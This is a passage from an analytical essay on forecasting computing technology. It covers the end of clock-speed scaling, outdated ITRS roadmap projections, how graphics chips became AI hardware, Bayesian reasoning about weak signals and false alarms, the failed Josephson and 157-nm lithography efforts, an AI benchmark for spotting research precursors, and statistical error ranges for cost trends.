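Here $S$ is the change in voltage that changes the current tenfold. In an ordinary transistor, $S$ cannot go below about 60 millivolts at room temperature, however small the transistor is. If engineers lower the supply voltage but not the threshold, the transistor switches slowly, so they have to lower both. With a realistic $S$ of 90 millivolts, cutting the threshold from 0.40 to 0.28 volts, as one generation of scaling requires, multiplies the leakage by about 20. Naffziger (2006), a processor designer, reported a steep trade-off between speed and leakage in practice. Among chips of a single design, a 25% spread in top speed went with a more than threefold spread in leakage.

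Electrons also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once it was less than about seven atoms thick, as Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains. Manufacturers largely solved that problem with the new insulating material of 2007. They had no comparable fix for the threshold, and supply voltages stopped falling near 1 volt.

The industry had in fact departed from Dennard's rules well before then. According to the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2005), voltage had historically fallen to only 0.85 of its old value per generation, while clock frequency had doubled. With twice as many transistors, the energy a full-sized chip uses per clock cycle then changes by a factor of

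$$2 \times 0.7 \times 0.85^2 \approx 1.01.$$

If the energy used per clock cycle stays the same, a chip's power doubles whenever its clock speed does. Chips could handle the extra heat only while they were running below their temperature limit.

### From 73 gigahertz to 12

The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) projected that the fastest on-chip clocks would rise from 5.2 gigahertz in 2005 to 73.1 in 2020, with growth of about 17% a year after 2007. The ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2007) cut the rate to about 8%, and the 2011 edition cut it again to about 4%. Over ten years, those rates would multiply clock speed by 4.8, 2.2 and 1.5 respectively. Intel's fastest desktop chips went from 3.8 gigahertz in 2005 to 4.2 in 2015, a factor of 1.1. The 4% rate was more accurate, as Intel's desktop chips went from 3.9 gigahertz in 2011 to 5.3 in 2021, a factor of 1.4.

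The table compares three editions with the fastest processors on sale. The figures for 2007 to 2013 are for IBM's server chips, which were faster than ordinary desktop chips.

| Year | 2001 edition (GHz) | 2005 edition (GHz) | 2007 edition (GHz) | Fastest chips on sale (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | – | 3.8 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
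| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | About 5 |
| 2020 | – | 73.1 | 12.4 | About 5.3 |

The 2005 edition's clock projection for 2020 was too high by a factor of 14, and the 2007 edition's by a factor of 2.3. The roadmap's own *System Drivers Summary* (2013) makes a similar comparison, plotting successive ITRS clock projections against a Stanford database of real processors.

The 2007 edition was the first to include a power limit in the clock projection, and it gave the need to keep a chip under 200 watts as one reason for the lower rate. The 2005 edition already had a limit of 198 watts from 2008 onward, but in a separate table from the one in which clock speed rose almost sevenfold between 2008 and 2020. Another chapter of the 2005 edition warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed the power limit almost fourfold by 2020.

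### Forecasts or targets?

It may be unfair to call the 73 gigahertz figure a failed forecast, because the ITRS described its numbers both as predictions and as industry needs. The foreword to the *Executive Summary* (2001) says that the document "predicts the main trends" over 15 years. Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, who worked on the same edition, describe it as a consensus on the industry's research and development needs. In *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002), Kahng, who chaired the design group, lists "Requirement" versus "Prediction" among the project's tensions.

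Kahng's slides also trace the 17% to the historical rate at which transistors had become faster, which the ITRS adopted as a goal for high-performance chips. The 2005 edition then applied the same rate to the clock of the whole processor. In 2007 the ITRS kept 17% as the target for the transistor and reduced only the clock. Readers could easily take the column containing this figure for a forecast, although the figure began as a target.

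This explains the high numbers, but a set of targets should at least be achievable together. The timing was also poor. Intel had canceled a 4-gigahertz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and was selling processors with two cores by May 2005. That July, according to *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005), Texas Instruments executive Bob Doering called the proposed 2005 roadmap "significantly more aggressive than previous versions" on several measures of scaling.

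### From faster cores to more cores

Once clock speeds stopped rising, designers used the extra transistors to add cores, which are complete processors on a shared chip. A common rule of thumb is that a core's performance grows with the square root of its area, while its power grows in proportion to the area. A core four times as large is therefore only twice as fast. Four small cores use the same area and power as the large one but do twice as much work, provided that a programmer can split the work between them. In general, splitting work across $n$ small cores gives $\sqrt{n}$ times the performance of one large core with the same total area.

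Many programs are hard to split across cores, and the National Research Council warned in 2011 that chips with many cores would soon reach their own power limit. But when clock speeds stopped rising, hardware that was already parallel became much more competitive, and millions of people had such hardware in their computers for playing games.

### How graphics chips became AI chips

A graphics chip computes the colors of millions of pixels many times a second, mostly by applying the same short calculation to each pixel independently. Early chips could do only the calculations their designers had wired in. From 2001, Nvidia and ATI let programmers write some of these calculations, and by 2003 the chips could handle fractional numbers precisely enough for other kinds of work.

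To use a graphics chip for anything but graphics, researchers still had to write the calculation as a drawing task. For matrix multiplication, a researcher stored a matrix as an image, with numbers in place of colors, and wrote the multiplication as a shading effect. The researcher then told the chip to draw a rectangle and read the answer from the resulting picture.

In 2004 the South Korean researchers Kyoung-Su Oh and Keechul Jung used an ATI graphics card to run a small neural network that found text in images, and reported a 20-fold speedup. A year later Dave Steinkraus, Ian Buck and Patrice Simard trained a two-layer network on a graphics card more than three times as fast as on an ordinary processor. They argued that special hardware for machine learning usually fails because it is expensive, soon out of date and lacks software, whereas every PC already had a graphics chip. Buck later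 led the development of CUDA at Nvidia, which released it in 2007. CUDA let programmers write for the chip in a version of C, so they no longer had to express their computations as graphics operations.

In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used graphics processors to train large networks up to 70 times as fast as on a dual-core processor, cutting one job from weeks to about a day. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained a network on 1.2 million photographs in under a week, using two graphics cards made for games. The network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

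Even then, the outcome was not obvious to everyone. In the same year, Google researchers trained a network with a billion connections on 16,000 ordinary processor cores. In 2013, Adam Coates and colleagues at Stanford and Nvidia trained a network of the same size in a few days on three machines with graphics cards. Nvidia later added circuits designed for matrix multiplication, starting with a data-center chip in 2017.

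### Who saw it coming?

None of these early papers forecast that graphics processors would supply most of the world's AI computing. Raina and colleagues came closest, writing that the processors could "revolutionize the applicability" of deep learning without labeled examples. They were right about the hardware but wrong about the method, since the 2012 breakthrough used labeled photographs. Nvidia itself promoted CUDA mainly for science, engineering and finance.

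The 2005 ITRS chapter on system drivers was broadly right in predicting that specialized engines, including ones for graphics, would take over work from general-purpose cores. It estimated the efficiency advantage of hardwired circuits at up to 10,000 times. But the ITRS expected graphics engines to be used only for graphics. As late as 2014, *The ITRS MPU and SOC System Drivers* modeled graphics processors as "uncore" components, the parts of a microprocessor outside its main cores. This model suited laptop chips but left out the market that would soon matter most.

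In *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, supercomputing veterans Dongarra, Reed and Gannon look back on how generative AI has changed their field since 2023. They conclude that the change was more dramatic than even the most disruptive forecasts might have suggested. Specialists can evidently be surprised by the scale of a shift years after its direction has become clear.

### The hardware lottery

The 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, helps explain why a device list would miss such a change. She argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are her main example. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had the central training method, backpropagation, and an effective design for recognizing images. But the processors of the time were built to carry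 out instructions one after another, which suited the rule-based AI that was then popular. Neural networks succeeded only after hardware made for another purpose happened to suit them.

A result from 2010 supports her. Dan Cireşan and colleagues took an old-fashioned network and ordinary backpropagation, made the network much larger and trained it on graphics cards. It set a record for reading handwritten digits, with an error rate of 0.35%. But they also used large numbers of artificially distorted training images, and the 2012 result depended on a collection of labeled photographs that did not exist before 2009. Hardware was one of several things that neural networks had lacked, and there is no way to test how much difference better chips alone would have made in the 1990s.

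Hooker also worries that popular algorithms become entrenched, because chip designers optimize for them and ideas that need different hardware become more expensive to try. Dongarra and colleagues collected figures that show how far this has gone. From Nvidia's H200 to its Vera Rubin chip, the speed of the 16-bit matrix arithmetic used in AI rises from 989 to 4,000 trillion operations per second, while the speed of the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific simulations need falls from 67 to 33 trillion.

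A forecaster who accepts even part of this argument has to judge devices and algorithms together. A new device may fail because no popular algorithm suits it, and an existing chip may become far more important because it suits a neglected algorithm. A list that scores devices only on speed, energy and reliability would miss both possibilities.

### Could a scan have caught either change?

A scan could have caught the end of rising clock speeds, because the evidence was public. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, an online review of the literature, finds that Dennard's 1974 paper pointed out that one type of leakage current would not scale. In 1995 Dennard and two colleagues judged that leakage would stay manageable until about 2004. Growth in clock speeds was also slowing. Figures in Young's *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors* (2005) imply growth of about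 50% a year from 1997 to 2001, but only 17% from 2001 to 2005.

A better projection was already available. Kahng's slides include a scenario "without innovation" from the 2000 update of the roadmap, in which clock speed doubled every four years until 2005 and every six years after that. Starting from 1.7 gigahertz in 2001, this gives 3.4 in 2005 and 4.8 in 2008, very close to what happened. For 2016 it gives about 12 gigahertz, well above the real figure, but the main projection in the 2001 edition was 28.8.

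Power would have been the most useful quantity to monitor. The 2005 edition allowed a high-performance chip 167 watts in 2005 and 198 watts from 2008, an increase of 19%. If energy per clock cycle stays constant, as it had historically, clock frequency growth of 17% a year uses up that margin in about 13 months. This calculation required comparing two tables, but no knowledge of new devices.

The evidence could not show whether engineers would find a way around the problem, as they often had before. Etiemble quotes a former chairman of the ITRS as saying that the right improvements have always proved predictions of engineering limits wrong. The 2001 edition of the ITRS warned that a "Red Brick Wall" of unsolved problems might stop transistors from shrinking as early as 2003, but it did not. In the same year, according to Kapoor (2011), Pat Gelsinger of Intel expected processors of 10 to 30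 gigahertz within ten years, and said that they would give off as much heat for their size as a nuclear reactor if nothing changed. Gelsinger was right about the physics but assumed that the industry would solve the problem without giving up those speeds.

The rise of graphics chips would have been much harder to catch. Software that detects growing clusters of papers would have found little, because before 2009 only a few researchers were running neural networks on graphics chips, and most of the field had lost interest in neural networks. A good analyst could still have noticed that separate groups were reporting large speedups on a cheap product that was improving quickly for other reasons. By 2009 that was enough to forecast that graphics chips would be the cheapest way to train large neural networks if such networks turned out to be useful.

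The "if" was the difficult part, and few chip experts were in a position to judge it. Graphics chips also had rivals. IBM, Sony and Toshiba had developed the Cell processor for the PlayStation 3, and IBM used a version of it in the fastest supercomputer of 2008. Intel was working on a many-core graphics chip called Larrabee. Someone scanning the field in 2009 could reasonably have listed all three as promising parallel hardware, but would have needed another reason to pick the one that won.

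## Why do promising signals so often mislead?

Of the three kinds of parallel hardware that looked promising in 2009, only the graphics chip became important for AI. Careful analysts should expect such results. When few technologies succeed, even a fairly reliable signal of success will appear mostly in technologies that fail, because there are so many more of them.

### What one signal is worth

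Suppose that analysts watch 1,000 technologies, of which 5%, or 50, will succeed. A signal, such as a laboratory result that beats CMOS on some measure, appears for 80% of the future successes and 20% of the rest. (The figures are illustrative.) It then appears for 40 technologies that will succeed and 190 that won't, so the chance that a technology with the signal will succeed is

$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{40}{230} \approx 17\%.$$

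The signal has more than tripled the chance of success, but more than four in five of these alarms are still false.

Odds make it easier to add further evidence. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19. The signal is four times as likely to appear for a success as for a failure, so seeing it multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 19. A second signal with the same rates raises the odds to 16 to 19, or about 46%. This assumes the two signals are independent, meaning that among failures, technologies with the first signal are no more likely than the others to show the second, and that the same is true among successes.

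The result depends heavily on the base rate:

| Share of watched technologies that will succeed | Chance after one signal | Chance after two independent signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% |
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |

The base rate for new computing devices is poorly known. The 2003 watch list is compatible with anything from zero to about 20% of such devices becoming a main part of AI computing, so two analysts could agree on every signal and still have very different expectations. New devices also go on sale much more often than they become a main part of AI computing, so the same signal justifies far more confidence in the first outcome than in the second.

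### Several signals from one source

Analysts seldom get a second signal that is independent of the first. IBM's attempt to build a superconducting computer shows why. The design used Josephson junctions, switches made of two superconductors separated by a very thin insulating layer. In 1966 Juri Matisoo of IBM showed that a junction could switch in less than a nanosecond.

Josephson computing appeared to have broad support by 1981. The US National Security Agency (NSA) was paying about a quarter of the costs of IBM's program, AT&T and Sperry had their own projects, Japanese laboratories were starting work, and magazines were predicting a new era of fast computing. But nearly all of this support stemmed from IBM's work. *Between research and development* (Mody, 2016) recounts that the NSA had followed that work closely before funding it, that AT&T and Sperry ran their much smaller projects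 in case IBM succeeded, and that IBM's publicity attracted the press. *Josephson computer technology* (Hayakawa, 1986), written by the leader of one of the Japanese projects, attributes the Japanese work to the attention IBM's circuits had received. IBM canceled its program in September 1983.

Dependence of this kind makes a second signal much less informative. Suppose the first signal is funding, and among funded technologies, a wave of papers follows for 95% of those that succeed and 80% of those that fail, because funded researchers publish either way. The papers then multiply the odds of success by only $0.95/0.80 \approx 1.19$, which raises the chance of success from 17% to 20% rather than to 46%.

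Signals can also share a cause that has little to do with how well the technology works. In June 2026 a photonic computing laboratory opened in Shanghai, backed by Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the startup Lightelligence. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) connects it to China's search for alternatives to restricted American chips. Export controls give funders in China a reason to support optical chips even if they are worse than the chips available elsewhere, and more funding leads to more papers and news. The laboratory's own director said that researchers still had to overcome fundamental scientific challenges to reach the theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*).

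An industry can create the same effect with a shared plan. Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. Around 2002 they were preparing to move from a wavelength of 193 nanometers to 157. *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (Lin, 2003) cites estimates that makers of printing machines had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the change. Suppliers of lens materials, light-sensitive coatings, masks and inspection tools had invested too. Each of these half a dozen industries was investing largely because it expected the others to, so counting their investments would have overstated the independent support for the technology. Then Intel decided to skip 157 nanometers, and by early 2004 the industry had effectively abandoned it.

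A second signal deserves nearly full weight if its source could easily have reported the opposite. For example, a rival laboratory that measures the same chip and confirms the result would have been happy to report a failure.

### Efficient components in ordinary systems

Laboratories often report the performance of the new component alone. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* (2025), the company's photonic processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. That is about 41 trillion operations per joule if only the light is counted, but 0.82 trillion, fifty times less, if all the power is. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second at 400 watts, or 0.78 trillion per joule. The two chips use different number formats, so the comparison is rough, but the photonic processor's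 large advantage clearly disappears when all its power is counted.

Much of the remaining energy in such chips goes into converting numbers between digital and analog form and between electricity and light. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing*, object that performance estimates often assume ideal converters. They simulated three optical designs with more realistic ones. The best might reach 15 trillion operations per joule, while another could not exceed 0.4 trillion. IBM's Hermes, an analog chip that uses electricity instead of light, achieves 9.76 trillion. (Several of the researchers work at IBM.)

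If a new component replaces one that accounts for a share $s$ of a system's energy, and uses $k$ times less, the whole system improves by a factor of

$$G = \frac{1}{1 - s + s/k}.$$

Even with an enormous $k$, the gain cannot exceed $1/(1-s)$, and the same limit applies to later improvements. In ISAAC, a design that multiplies matrices in resistance-change memory, the converters and other supporting circuits use roughly half the energy of each processing block, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). A memory array that used no energy would therefore cut the block's consumption only by about half. Higher precision makes the problem worse. Where electrical noise is the limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples a converter's power, so four more bits would take about 256 times as much.

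Headlines can also mislead. In July 2026, *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough* (Zhang, 2026) reported on a Peking University system that links standard electronic chips. Electronic circuits still do the computing, and light only carries data between them, as *Przyspieszyli kluczową technologie ponad sto razy* (Łysoń, 2026) explains. Anyone who filed the story under optical computing would have recorded a signal for the wrong technology.

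### A rival that keeps improving

In 1980 IBM asked a committee under the physicist Emerson Pugh to look 15 years ahead and compare Josephson circuits with silicon bipolar transistors, which fast computers used at the time. The committee estimated that Josephson chips could someday be three to six times as fast for the same power. It also found that silicon had shrunk further without overheating than anyone had hoped when IBM's Josephson program began. Later that year 12 of the 15 members of a task force voted to cancel the program, but IBM appointed a new manager and gave it two more years. By 1983 a second study found that even the most optimistic estimates for Josephson chips were less competitive with silicon.

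If a new device is $a$ times better than its rival and the rival doubles in performance every $d$ years, the lead lasts

$$T = d \log_2 a$$

years, assuming that the new device doesn't improve. In an undated report, Tech Monitor described a simple Josephson processor from Fujitsu that was 25 times faster than its silicon counterparts. With silicon doubling every two years, that lead would last a little over nine years. But the devices on the 2003 watch list that reached the market typically took about 17 years from first demonstration to first product. To stay ahead for that long, a device would need an initial lead of about 360 times. If silicon doubled only every five years, a lead of 11 times would be enough. This particular cause of false alarms therefore becomes weaker as CMOS slows down, and the record of earlier decades may be too discouraging a guide.

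Japan's government program ran from 1981 to 1989 and reached the same conclusion as IBM's. Silicon's progress was only one reason, and veterans of the IBM program still disagree about what justified the cancellation. Some blame Josephson memory, which was hard to miniaturize, or gates that occasionally failed to reset between steps.

### Problems with manufacturing and software

A single fast switch is also weak evidence that a factory can make a million of them. IBM built its junctions from lead alloys, which were so soft that other metals could diffuse into them at room temperature. The junctions changed in storage, and few large chips worked. By 1986, according to Hayakawa, IBM and the Japanese company NTT had made memories of about a thousand bits, but nobody had got one to work fully.

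The weak point of 157-nanometer printing was its lenses, which required scarce and expensive calcium fluoride crystals. Hogan reports in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* that much of the industry gave up on the technology because of the crystals' scarcity and cost. The physics was sound, so a scan of physics results would not have revealed the problem.

The Cell processor had factories and customers, but it was hard to program. Most of its cores had 256 kilobytes of memory each, and programmers had to write explicit instructions to move data in and out. IBM dropped the planned successor in 2009. Nvidia's chips weren't easy to program either, but Nvidia spent years improving its software tools before there was a large AI market.

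### Claims made to raise money

Investment can mislead forecasters even when investors risk their own money. In the early 1980s, the computer makers Sperry and Digital Equipment invested in Trilogy, a company founded by the well-known computer designer Gene Amdahl that planned to build a mainframe from chips far larger than usual. Trilogy never shipped a product. *8 epic startup failures trilogy* (2025), a blog post, reports that both investors wrote off large parts of their stakes. Very large chips did eventually reach the market, and the American company Cerebras has sold AI processors the size of a whole silicon wafer since 2019. But the investment in Trilogy would have misled anyone planning ten years ahead in 1982.

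Startup announcements are even weaker evidence. In December 2026 Ceres Compute announced $65 million in funding and an optical processor for 256-by-256 matrices, which it said had up to 100 times the energy efficiency of conventional chips. According to GeekRadar's *Ceres puts light to work in an AI chip* (2026), the announcement named no system for comparison and gave no measurement of a complete system. The efficiency claim may be correct, but a company raising money will choose its most flattering comparison whether or not its chip will succeed. Such claims are therefore almost as common among failures as among successes, and they barely change the odds. A published measurement that could have turned out badly for the company would be stronger evidence.

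### A correct minority

The signals discussed so far pointed to technologies that failed. Expert surveys can also obscure a signal for a technology that succeeds, as Japan's may have done with cloned livestock. The chip industry also had a minority whose view proved correct.

Immersion lithography puts a layer of water between the lens and the silicon so that 193-nanometer light can print finer patterns. Specialists had known of the idea since the 1980s, but most expected to need it only after they ran out of shorter wavelengths. In July 2002 Burn Lin, of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, told a workshop on 157-nanometer lithography that immersion had better prospects. Eighteen months later, more than 350 representatives of 120 companies met in Los Angeles and picked immersion as the most likely technology for 2007 and 2009. It reached mass production at about that time.

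Suppose someone had surveyed 20 specialists in early 2002, and three had expected immersion by 2007 and the other 17 not before 2012. The median would have been 2012 or later, the same as if the three had answered "never". Publishing the full spread of answers would have revealed the three early forecasts, but readers would have had little reason to believe them, because most small minorities of experts turn out to be wrong.

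### Hindsight

People remember signals selectively once they know the outcome. The IBM physicists Rolf Landauer and Robert Keyes are remembered for seeing through unconventional computing schemes, including Josephson logic. Mody checked what they wrote at the time and found that in 1975 Keyes had called Josephson devices "the most likely candidate" for the logic of a much larger and faster computer. Both men were unconvinced but willing to be persuaded.

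Research on weak signals has a similar difficulty. In van Veen's *Straws That Tell the Wind* (2020), 13 experienced managers recalled signals they had missed, misread or interpreted correctly. Interviews like these inevitably underrepresent signals that managers ignored and that came to nothing, because nobody has a reason to remember them. Her second study avoided this problem by giving 20 managers the same set of signals to interpret. The further a signal was from what a manager already knew, the less the manager interpreted it, which suggests that early signs of an unfamiliar kind of computer would be hard to recognize.

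Studying famous successes can supply the 80% in the earlier calculation, which is the share of successes that showed the signal, but not the 20%, which is the share of failures that showed it. If 80% of the failures had also shown the signal, it would be worthless, yet a history of successes would look exactly the same.

### BackTrend, a test with known answers

In *BackTrend*, published in September 2026, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues tested whether AI systems can find early signals when researchers already know the answers. They started with 25 AI research topics that a European Commission report had identified as established by 2024, such as large language models and machine unlearning (making a trained model forget some of its data). They then worked backward to find each topic's precursors, which are once-obscure research directions that later became important to it.

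A language model read the summaries of papers from 2019 to 2023 and extracted 133,426 candidates. Some were research problems and others were methods. A candidate had to pass four numerical tests:

- Its share of the topic's papers had to follow a rising exponential trend.
- It had to have been faint before the rise began.
- The growth had to last until 2023, apart from small dips.
- Its share in 2024 had to be at least 1.2 times its earlier peak.

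For the last test, the researchers counted 2024 papers that cited a candidate's early papers, because the name of a research direction often changes as it grows. Retrieval-augmented language models, which look up documents before answering, were one candidate that passed. Their share rose from 0.03 times its 2023 level in 2019 to 2.95 times that level in 2024.

Only 125 candidates passed all four tests. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand and kept 66, made up of 34 problems and 32 methods. That is about one in 2,000 of all the candidates. These candidates are much narrower than the technologies on a watch list, but the figure shows how low a base rate can be before any filtering.

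Zhou and colleagues gave each of seven AI systems a topic and asked for at least ten precursors, using only evidence from before 2024. They measured success mainly by the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of guesses that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of true precursors that the system finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A system that makes ten guesses and finds one of four precursors has a precision of 10%, a recall of 25% and an F1 score of about 14%. The F1 formula prevents a system from scoring well by making hundreds of guesses or a single safe one.

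The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an average F1 score of 10.1%, and its first ten guesses recovered 18.5% of the precursors. GPT-5.4 scored 5.7% and recovered 14.4%. Many wrong guesses concerned a neighboring problem or were too broad or too narrow.

The F1 scores make the systems look worse than they were. Most lists contained only one or two precursors, so most of the ten guesses had to be wrong. Even a system that found every precursor with exactly ten guesses per list would average only about 33%. Some guesses scored as wrong were also reasonable. When two people judged a sample of 100 without seeing the official answers, one found 57% plausible and the other 49%. But some of the language models had trained on text from after 2023, which may have included how the topics developed and would then raise their scores. The recovery rate of 18.5% is more informative than the F1 scores because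 extra guesses don't lower it.

A horizon scanner faces a harder task than a system tested on BackTrend. The tested system is given a topic that succeeded and only has to identify what led up to it. A scanner looking for the next computing paradigm has to start from hundreds of topics without knowing which, if any, will succeed. BackTrend therefore can't measure how many false alarms a system would raise in open-ended scanning. Each of its 25 topics has a list of problems and a list of methods, and 20 of these 50 lists contain no confirmed precursors. These 20 are the closest cases to open-ended scanning, and every guess about them would have counted as a false alarm, but Zhou and colleagues excluded them because F1 is undefined for an empty list.

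### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Defenders of horizon scanning reply that false alarms are acceptable. Looking into a technology that fails might cost a few weeks of work, while missing one that succeeds could cost a company its market. This is a good argument under a condition that one can write down. Let $p$ be the chance of success after the signal, $C$ the cost of responding, and $B$ the loss that an early response would prevent if the technology succeeds. Responding is worthwhile on average if

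$$pB > C.$$

If $p$ is 17%, the benefit must be nearly six times the cost. If the base rate is 1% instead of 5%, $p$ falls to 4% and the benefit must be about 26 times the cost. A $100,000 study that could prevent a $10 million loss easily meets either threshold, but a $5 billion factory needs a far larger benefit or much better evidence.

AT&T and Sperry met this condition more easily than IBM did. Their Josephson projects were about a tenth the size of IBM's, which cost about $20 million a year at its peak, but would still have given them a start if IBM had succeeded. Mody credits IBM's project with about 90 patents and with training people who later helped IBM move its computers to the kind of transistor used in CMOS. Such by-products reduce the net cost of a false alarm, but nobody can count on them in advance.

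$B$ is easy to overestimate because it includes only the losses that an early response would prevent. A warning has no benefit if it leaves no useful action, however large the loss. The benefit of acting early may also go to someone else. In 2004 Intel gave Cymer $20 million to develop a light source for extreme ultraviolet printing, which uses a much shorter wavelength than 157 nanometers. Production was planned for 2009, but the technology succeeded about ten years late, and TSMC and Samsung used it in mass production several years before Intel did.

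The cost $C$ has to cover every alarm, including the false ones. In the example of 1,000 technologies, the signal leads to 230 responses, only 40 of them to technologies that succeed. If an organization can investigate only 20 technologies a year, the false alarms also take time away from the real ones. Managers who have seen a dozen false alarms may ignore the next warning, even if it is correct.

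## Can computing power be forecast without knowing which technology will supply it?

Analysts can try to forecast results such as how much computing a dollar will buy in 2041 without knowing which device will supply it. This is reasonable because computing has become cheaper for more than a century, even as its hardware changed several times, and researchers have measured how far off such forecasts tend to be. For the next 10 to 15 years, extending the trend gives a usable forecast, though with a very wide range. Forecasts past about 2040 may depend on a new paradigm, because CMOS could by then be close to its physical limits.

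### One trend through five technologies

Ray Kurzweil makes the boldest case for forecasting from trends. He charted the computing power per dollar of 49 well-known machines, from the punch-card equipment of the 1890 US census through relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In an essay for the website Edge, he calls Moore's law the fifth paradigm of computing. In the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he argues that each paradigm improves exponentially, levels off and gives way to another. For example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then transistors took over.

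Kurzweil (2006) accepts that many specific developments are hard to predict but thinks the cost of computing is not. He said of its cost in 2010, "I can give you a figure and it is likely to be correct." If he is right, planners who only need to know how much computing will be available can ignore which devices will supply it.

But Kurzweil's history contains only four changes of technology. Suppose each successor had an independent chance $p$ of arriving soon enough. The probability that all four did is $p^4$, which is above 5% for any $p$ above about 47%. The record is therefore compatible with roughly even odds for the next change. Kurzweil also chose the five paradigms after he knew which ones had led to modern computers.

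The successor technologies also had other uses before computers came to depend on them: relays in telephone exchanges, vacuum tubes in radios and transistors in hearing aids. A trend in computing power is much easier to sustain when factories already make the next device for other customers.

### Two forecasts from the 1970s

In 1975 Gordon Bell, head of research and development at Digital Equipment, forecast that the price of a shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would fall from $1,000,000 to $8,000 by 1997. He also forecast that a small single-user machine would cost $100. Bell and Gray (1997) report in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* that both predictions proved accurate. The first implies that the price fell by about 20% a year for 22 years, and Bell did not have to say which chips would make that possible.

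Bell was assessing his own forecasts, and he admits that those about software, such as speech recognition, were too optimistic. He also failed to predict the most important consequence of the falling prices, that people would buy 100 million personal computers a year.

Bell and Gray's 1997 chapter used a projection from the American chip industry's roadmap that memory chips would hold 64 gigabits (8 gigabytes) in 2010. Manufacturers were selling chips of 2 to 4 gigabits that year, and the largest on sale in 2024 held 32. The same roadmap projected that processors would carry out 15 billion instructions a second by 2010. Desktop chips did exceed that figure, but only when the work of several cores is added together. The trend continued after clock speeds stopped rising only because it now measured the combined output of a chip's cores instead of the speed of a single processor.

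*Computers in the 1980s* (Turn, 1974), a RAND paper, projected the speed, power use, cost and size of two kinds of circuit, bipolar and metal-oxide-semiconductor (MOS), from 1975 to 1990. Turn used these projections to work out how fast processors with several architectures would run. CMOS, a form of MOS, replaced bipolar circuits in the fastest computers during the 1990s, so Turn had included the eventual winner. He could cover both kinds because both were already in production and had trends to extend.

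Bell and Gray drew a lesson about all forecasters from earlier visionaries, writing that "our grasp of future technologies is probably completely wrong". Charles Babbage foresaw the digital computer but planned to build it from gears, and Vannevar Bush imagined a linked library of documents stored on photographic film.

### How wrong a trend is likely to be

A performance curve is a fitted trend of cost or performance against time or cumulative production. Most such curves come without a tested margin of error. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, set out to supply one. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y_t$, as a random walk with drift:

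$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

Here $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the cost is falling, and $n_t$ is a random shock with standard deviation $s$. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so a bad year raises the expected cost in every later year. The more usual method fits a straight line to the logarithms and assumes that the cost always returns to that line, which makes long forecasts look more certain than they are.

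A forecaster estimates the drift from the last $m$ yearly changes and extends it $h$ years ahead. The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks accumulate, which adds a variance of $s^2$ for each year, or $s^2h$ in total. The estimated drift is also slightly off, with a variance of $s^2/m$, and multiplying this error by $h$ years multiplies its variance by $h^2$. If the yearly shocks are uncorrelated, the total is

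$$\text{variance} = s^2\left(h + \frac{h^2}{m}\right).$$

For a technology with yearly noise of 0.1, or about 10%, and ten years of data, a forecast 15 years ahead has a variance of $0.01 \times (15 + 22.5) = 0.375$. Most of this variance comes from not knowing the drift exactly. The standard deviation is the square root, 0.61, and 95% of outcomes fall within 1.96 standard deviations, or 1.2. Since these are logarithms, the range is a factor of $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ either way. If the forecast is $1, the actual cost should lie between about 30 cents and $3.30.

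Computer hardware is noisier than that. The next table applies the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for three technologies, again with ten years of data and a 15-year horizon.

| Technology | Yearly noise | Expected improvement in cost | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.24 | 1,800-fold | 100-fold to 32,000-fold |
| Main-memory chips (DRAM) | 0.38 | 850-fold | 9-fold to 82,000-fold |
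| Solar panels | 0.15 | 4.5-fold | From a third more expensive to 27-fold |

Even these ranges are somewhat too narrow. The forecaster also has to estimate the noise, which widens the factor of 3.3 in the example to about 4, and one year's shock tends to resemble the last one's, which widens the range further. But a wide range can still be enough to make a decision. If the trend holds, someone who needs transistors to become at least 50 times cheaper within 15 years can be fairly confident that they will.

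Farmer and Lafond tested the approach by making forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on the previous five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as the model predicts once it allows for correlated shocks. Far fewer of their series were long enough to test the longest horizons.

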